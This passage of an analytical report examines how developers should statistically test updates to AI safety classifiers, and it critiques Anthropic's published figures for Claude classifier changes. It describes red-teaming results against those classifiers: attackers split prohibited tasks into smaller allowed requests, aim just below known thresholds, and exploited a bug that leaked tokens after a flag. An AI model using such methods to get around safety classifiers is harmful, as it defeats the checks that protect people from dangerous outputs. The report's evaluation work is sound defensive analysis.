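Comparing each update only with the last approved version let the classifier lose about 7 points. Comparing only with the original prevented that loss but let later updates undo improvements, because a version could be much worse than the best earlier one and still beat a weak original. Comparing with every approved version was the only policy that did well in both cases. It needs no correction for the number of earlier versions, because a proposed update has to match all of them.

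The error budget in that policy limits a different problem, the growing chance of approving a bad update as tests are repeated. If a developer tests five unacceptable updates at the 5% level on separate data, the chance that at least one passes can reach 23%. Feng and colleagues limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time periods, and each test used up part of that allowance until the test fell outside the window. With no time limit, the allowance would eventually run out and good updates would stop passing. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic rules in between.

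When every proposal was a large improvement, the policy's average sensitivity over the whole period was only slightly lower, at 75.3% compared with 77.1% when proposals had to match only the last approved version. It did badly when the versions' relative performance kept changing, averaging 68.7% compared with 71.2% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the error guarantee holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. That is a serious limitation for safety classifiers, since attackers can find a weakness in the newer version after it has passed.

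### Using the same test set again

Harmful items are expensive, so developers will want to reuse them across updates. Developers learn something about the test set from each result, even if nobody sees the items. Versions that pass by luck become the starting point for later versions, which increasingly fit the test set's peculiarities.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated an extreme case in which the original model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed modifications were unacceptable. The simulated developer learned only whether each modification had passed on the same 100 test cases, and used these results to search for ones that would pass. With each test run at the 10% significance level, at least one bad modification passed in 75% of runs. The tests indicated that the area under the curve, a measure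 of how well a model ranks cases, had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025.

Their remedy is to keep reporting only pass or fail, and to correct for every modification the developer might have proposed. The second proposal can depend on whether the first passed, the third on both earlier results, and so on, so five updates involve 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible tests. Dividing 5% by 31 gives each test a significance level of 0.16%.

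That still takes fewer items than using a fresh set for each update. In the running example, one set of about 3,200 harmful items would give each of the five updates an 80% chance of passing if it is no worse than the version it is compared with. Five fresh sets with the same overall risk would need about 11,000 items in total. But the calculation no longer holds if the developer sees which items the new version missed, or even its miss rate, because there are then far more than two possible next steps.

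The simple correction is too strict for a longer series of updates, since the number of possible tests doubles with each update. Feng and colleagues make it less strict by recycling the error level, so that when a modification passes, its share is added to the error level for later tests. In a simulation with 15 opportunities to update and mostly good proposals, an average of two modifications passed with the simple correction and 4.5 with recycling. With methods that also accounted for the similarity between successive models, the average was 5 to 5.5.

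### Choosing a policy for a series of updates

Zhang and colleagues mention a fixed reference version and a cumulative budget as ways to stop losses from adding up. The table compares these with two other policies over five updates. It assumes that the miss rate starts at 5% and that every test gives the right answer.

| Policy | Limit on the miss rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1-point margin against the previous version | 10% | Losses add up |
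| 1-point margin against a fixed reference version | 6% | Later improvements can be lost |
| 1 point in total, shared equally among the updates | 6% | About 34,000 harmful items per update |
| New test set for each update, 1-point margin against the previous version | 10% | Losses still add up |

Dividing the margin equally among five updates takes 25 times as many items per update, because each margin is one-fifth as wide. Dividing the error level instead, so that each update is tested at 1% rather than 5%, raises the number of items per update only from about 1,360 to 2,210. A developer who wants to limit the total loss should therefore measure it directly, by running the new version and the reference version on the same items.

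The comparison with a fixed reference needs more harmful items as new versions differ more from the reference. If the discordant share grew from 2.2% to 6%, the test would need about 3,700. The developer also has to keep the reference version running, which may be difficult if it depends on a model that a supplier has withdrawn.

Renewing the test set removes items that have leaked into training or that the developer has learned too much about, and it adds new kinds of attack. It doesn't prevent the classifier from gradually getting worse, and it can hide the decline, because a lower miss rate may only mean that the new items are easier. When the developer renews the set, it should therefore run the reference version on the new items too.

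A sensible policy for most safety classifiers would require each update to pass a comparison with both the previous version and a fixed reference, keep the miss rate below a ceiling, and use a test set that the developer renews on a schedule. The reference can change when a new version proves better than it, as Feng and colleagues allow in one of their policies, but never just because a year has passed. If the rules change so often that few items keep the same label, the comparison with the reference is no longer meaningful, and the ceiling becomes the main protection.

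## What have developers shown about their own classifier updates?

Anthropic has changed the safety classifiers used with its Claude models several times since 2025 and published figures on the results. The figures are good evidence that some updates greatly reduced the number of flagged requests, but they provide much less evidence about misses.

### Nineteen extra refusals

Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Adding the classifiers raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which they call a small increase. The error bars on their chart show 95% intervals based on the standard error of a proportion.

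The strength of the evidence for an increase depends on the analysis. If the researchers scored the main model's answers with and without the classifiers, the paired table would have 19 new refusals and none removed, because the classifiers never turn a refusal into an answer. The 95% Wilson interval for the increase would then be 0.24 to 0.59 percentage points, and McNemar's exact test would give p ≈ 0.000004.

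Treating the two refusal rates as separate samples would make the increase look doubtful. If the main model refused 1% of conversations on its own, the interval for the increase would run from about −0.05 to 0.81 percentage points. A developer using that analysis could report "no significant increase", even though the classifiers had caused all 19 extra refusals.

When they chose the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues allowed the false-positive rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat conversations with several turns. This limit is a reasonable margin for Claude.ai traffic too, although they did not set it for that traffic. The one-sided upper bound on the increase in the Claude.ai sample is 0.55 points, so the classifiers would narrowly fail a test with this margin. They would have passed if the same increase had been measured in 10,000 conversations.

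Some of the refusals may have been correct, so the rise in false positives could be slightly smaller than 0.38 points. There are only 19 conversations, so someone could check them all in an afternoon.

### From the prototype to a usable system

The 19 refusals measure the effect of adding a classifier where there was none. The same paper also describes an update. An early prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for a product. After the researchers improved their training method and reset the thresholds, a new system with the same rules had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. That drop is clear without a statistical test. The 1.74% isn't comparable with the 0.38 points, because the chemical-weapons classifiers enforced different rules.

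The evidence about the prototype's misses is harder to apply to the improved system. An estimated 183 active red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, and none found a technique that worked on all ten target questions. When the researchers replayed a tenth of the red-teamers' prompts, about 0.5% succeeded against the prototype and fewer against the improved system. But a model with no safeguards gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only about 16% of these prompts, partly because red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. So roughly five in six prompts couldn't show a difference between the versions.

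The red-teaming also found a bug that tests of the classifier's verdicts would have missed. One attack seemed to work on every question because a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer. An update can introduce the same kind of error, so the developer should test the deployed system as well as the classifier.

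The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, flagged 0.05% of live queries. This is about an eighth of the earlier 0.38 points, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the earlier one was measured per conversation. If each query has a 0.05% chance of a flag, a conversation with eight queries has about a 0.4% chance of at least one. The two systems could therefore be equally strict.

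Cunningham and colleagues also compared classifiers that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. This comparison is fairer because a difference in the number of attacks caught is then more likely to come from the classifiers themselves.

### Three updates to Fable 5

Anthropic said in its June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is a flag rate per session, and a session can contain many requests. Anthropic then updated the safeguards three times in three months.

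| Update | Headline figure | How Anthropic described the other error |
|---|---|---|
| June: block a reported way around the cyber classifier | Technique blocked in over 99% of cases | Flags harmless coding requests "more often" |
| August: narrow the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Still "generally" flags harmful and dual-use content |
| September: new cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer false positives | "Comparably robust" to Fable 5 |

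In each case, the headline figure measures the error that the update was meant to reduce. A non-inferiority test is most useful for the other error. Anthropic described that error mainly in words, although it also charted some of the September results.

For its June update, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. The 99% figure is good evidence that the update fixed this problem, but a test based on one known miss can't show whether the new classifier is better or worse than the old one against other techniques.

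According to Anthropic, the researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation who tested both versions agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Without error counts, readers can't tell whether the new version was better, worse or the same.

The benefit may also have been small. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it considered the behaviour routine defensive work. By September, it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. If the Amazon requests involved source code, some of June's successful blocks would have been false positives under September's rules.

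In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules, retrained it and measured about 85% fewer biology fallbacks "across our product surfaces". It published no sample size or interval, but a drop that large doesn't take much data to establish. If the old version had flagged 200 requests in a test and the new one flagged 30 of those, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from 79% to 89%.

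The number of fallbacks can't show whether the classifier now misses more harm, because harmful requests are probably a tiny share of fallbacks.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could mean 99.9% of the time or 90%. The old version blocked almost all biology queries, so it probably missed very few plain harmful requests, and the new version could hardly have missed fewer. A test could therefore have been fairly simple, since nearly every harmful request on which the versions disagreed would have been one that only the new version missed. Even reporting no misses in 300 unrelated harmful requests would have given readers an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate.

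In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a new model and new cyber safeguards, and repeated the biology figure. News coverage included Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The same two percentages appeared with several different meanings.

| Figure | Source | What fell |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Anthropic, August | Biology-related fallbacks |
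| 85% | Anthropic, September | Flags on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine |
| 85% | Axios | Interventions on medical or biology questions |
| 60% | Anthropic, September | Cybersecurity false positives |
| 60% | Anthropic, same announcement | Cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool |
| 60% | Axios | Cyber interventions per session, for some users |

The percentage drop in all biology fallbacks can understate the drop in fallbacks on elementary questions. Suppose 10 of every 100 biology fallbacks had been for professional research, which Fable still redirects to another model, and the rest had been for elementary questions. If the total fell to 15 and those 10 remained, fallbacks on elementary questions would have dropped from 90 to 5, or by 94%, while total fallbacks dropped by 85%.

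An average per session also doesn't show how many users benefit. Suppose that in 100 coding sessions, one user is interrupted 46 times, four users are interrupted once each and the rest never. If an update cuts the first user's interruptions to 16, the total falls from 50 to 20. That is 60% fewer interruptions per session, but four of the five affected users are interrupted as often as before.

Anthropic attributes part of the 60% reduction in interventions to its decision to allow vulnerability discovery. Suppose 40 of every 100 earlier interventions were on requests that the new rules permit, and the new classifier flags none of those but still flags 40 of the other 60. Interventions would have fallen by 60% overall, but by only a third on requests that the rule change didn't affect. The reduction would matter just as much to users, but less of it would come from a more accurate classifier.

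The baseline for the 60% reduction also matters, because the June update had increased false flags. If it raised them by 50%, a 60% reduction from the June level would leave them only 40% below the launch level. Anthropic measures the reduction against "the previous safeguards on Fable 5" but doesn't say whether those are the launch version or the June version.

### What Fable 5.1's system card adds

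Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has more evidence than the announcement. The new classifiers "fully saturate" a test made up of harmful cyber requests, meaning they caught essentially all of them. This rules out a high miss rate on similar requests, but a test this easy could fail to detect a small change in the miss rate or failures on harder requests.

The tests on vulnerability finding are more informative. Anthropic wanted Fable 5.1 to help people look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to lack the source code. The safeguards on another model, Sonnet 5, did not catch every prohibited request, so the test can detect a weaker classifier. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the permitted work than Fable 5. Anthropic notes that Fable 5.1's small advantage over Opus 5 is probably "within noise".

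Anthropic collected this traffic with its monitoring probes, and a language model graded it. The test therefore excluded any request that the probes missed. Because Fable 5.1's safeguards also start with a probe, the test may have left out the requests that those safeguards are most likely to miss.

Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive coding. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of these than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Using other models' traffic was sensible because people who had been repeatedly interrupted on Fable 5 may have stopped using it for this work. However, users of the older models may ask for different things than Fable users do.

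Anthropic also had a language model act as an automated attacker and try to get harmful work out of both versions. The attacker could see when the safeguards had blocked it, go back and try another approach, with a limit of 400 calls. After changing some of the tasks, Anthropic reran the older models so that every model faced the same set. Rerunning the models and letting the attacker adapt, which few published tests do, were both good choices.

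The conclusion that Fable 5.1 is "comparably robust" is still hard to interpret because Anthropic gives no margin for it. Anthropic ran the evaluation eight times per model, so even if the attacker failed at a particular task in all eight runs, its true chance of success at that task could be as high as 31%.

Three outside companies tested Fable 5.1 under contract. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and succeeded on only two, both dual-use. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the model and found no technique that worked across all tasks. In ten of its eleven reported breaks, its testers had divided a task into smaller requests that Anthropic's rules allow. A classifier could catch every prohibited single request and still be vulnerable to this method. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs used the same tasks as in earlier Anthropic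 tests, but human testers' skill and effort can vary between rounds.

Another part of the system card shows why published error ranges are useful. Anthropic tested the main models without their classifiers on harmful requests in seven languages. The next table converts the results into the share of requests that got a harmful response, assuming that the published ranges are 95% intervals and the samples are independent.

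| Setting | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer access, with no added instructions | 3.06% | 5.33% | +2.27 points (1.5 to 3.0) |
| Claude.ai, with its standard instructions | 0.46% | 0.47% | +0.01 points (−0.10 to 0.12) |

With a 1-point margin, Fable 5.1 clearly fails in the first setting and easily passes in the second. With a 20% relative margin, the second result would be inconclusive. Anthropic didn't set either margin, but it published the numbers, so readers can apply their own. It also acknowledged that the new model did worse without the added instructions.

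### What can a gate of 300 labels establish?

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a system that updates a safety classifier whenever its traffic changes. The system adds small probes that use the classifier's internal numbers to estimate whether each verdict is wrong, and leaves the classifier itself unchanged. It reverses a verdict if the probes indicate that the verdict is more likely wrong than right.

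When a monitor detects a change in traffic, the developer labels 300 items and retrains the probes. A gate then tests the retrained probes on 300 other items. It accepts them if, compared with before the traffic changed, measured recall has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and the measured false-positive rate has risen by no more than 5 points. If the probes fail, the developer can label more items and try again, up to four attempts in all.

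Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 changes in traffic to Llama Guard 3, a freely available classifier, by adding ten kinds of harmful content, with ten random repetitions of each. The gate accepted an update in 79 cases, 64 of them on the first attempt.

Accepted updates did not always help. Recall was higher than before the repair in only 44 of the 79 cases, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.37, treating the cases as independent). The median change was 1.4 points, smaller than the standard error of each measurement (3 to 7 points). At a recall of about 80%, standard errors that large imply that only about 30 to 180 of the 300 items were harmful.

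The gate applies the point-estimate rule described earlier, with no allowance for sampling error. The table shows the chance that an update would pass the recall check on one attempt, estimated with a normal model.

| True fall in recall | Standard error of 3 points | 5 points | 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 84% | 76% |
| 5 points | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 points | 5% | 16% | 24% |
| 15 points | under 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

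With a standard error of 5 points, an update that lowered recall by 10 points would pass one attempt in six. With four independent attempts, it would pass at least once about half the time. The real chance is probably lower, because the label totals suggest that all attempts in a case used the same 300 test items. However, reusing the items also creates bias.

A gate this small can catch a disastrous update. But it could show with 95% confidence that recall had fallen by less than 5 points only if the new probes' measured recall were about 3 points higher than the old standard's. An update that left recall unchanged would meet that condition only about a quarter of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 400 harmful items.

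The gate measures false positives more precisely, but its tolerance is very wide. In a separate test on the same dataset, the corrected classifier flagged 2.6% of harmless items, so a 5-point increase would nearly triple that rate.

Sandoval and Topcu's results show that whether a classifier passes can depend on the test set. In one case where no repair worked, they retrained the classifier itself and refitted the probes. All five versions trained this way passed on a larger test set, but one failed by a single harmful item on a new set of 300. Retraining without refitting the probes raised recall by about 6 points, but four of the five versions then flagged too many harmless items.

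The labels add further uncertainty because the language model that supplied them disagreed with the human labels on this dataset about 7% of the time, which is more than the 5-point tolerance.

The gate is easier to defend as an emergency measure. If a new kind of attack is already getting through, keeping the old version while collecting several hundred more harmful examples may be unsafe. A developer could use the small gate to approve a temporary repair, then run a proper non-inferiority test before making it permanent. Sandoval and Topcu also released their code and the results of each repetition, so readers can check far more than they can from most company announcements.

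### Reasons to withhold details

Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details "to preserve system security". An attacker with the test prompts could study which ones passed, and one who knew the thresholds could aim just below them. Attackers could also use miss rates for particular techniques to decide where to start. Publishing harmful prompts may spread dangerous information, and other developers may train on them, which would spoil them as test items.

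Privacy is another good reason not to publish the test requests. Real traffic makes a better sample than invented requests, but the people who wrote it didn't agree to publication. Anthropic graded the vulnerability-finding traffic in a way intended to protect users' privacy.

These reasons justify keeping the prompts secret, but they don't justify withholding every number. It would help an attacker very little to know the total number of harmful items that both versions missed, the number that only one missed, the margin, the number of unrelated prompts or the date of the test plan. For severe harms, a developer might reasonably worry that publishing even a total miss rate would encourage attackers. It could then publish only the upper bound for the increase in the miss rate and give the counts to a government tester.

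Companies also have commercial reasons to publicize a large reduction in interventions but not a small increase in misses. The founder of a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If companies give exact figures mainly for improvements, readers will get a misleading picture even if every published figure is correct.

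### What secrecy costs outside readers

Without counts or an interval, readers can't apply their own margin. A hospital might care only about fewer interruptions, while a public health agency would want to know how many more dangerous requests could get through. The August announcement gives a useful figure for interruptions, but it uses only the word "generally" to describe missed dangerous requests.

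Outsiders can't easily measure for themselves how an update changed a classifier's error rates. They can send harmless questions to the service before and after the update and count the flags, but they have to start before the old version is replaced. Measuring misses is harder because it requires dangerous requests and expert judgment about the answers, and sending those requests could get the tester's account closed.

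Classifier updates also make it harder to interpret tests of the main model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, says scores measured with the classifiers turned on are a "moving target" because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. The article explains that at launch, flagged requests in Claude Code went to a weaker model, and the tool recorded the switch in a separate log. An evaluator who didn't check the log could have credited Fable 5 with the weaker model's answers.

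The published scores for Fable 5.1 have a similar problem. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, the score rose from 17.1% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says that Fable 5 scored zero on any task where its safeguards intervened, while a fallback model completed such tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the 14-point gain may therefore come from the safeguards and the way Anthropic scored their interventions, rather than from a better model. If Anthropic published the number of interventions for each version, readers could work out how much.
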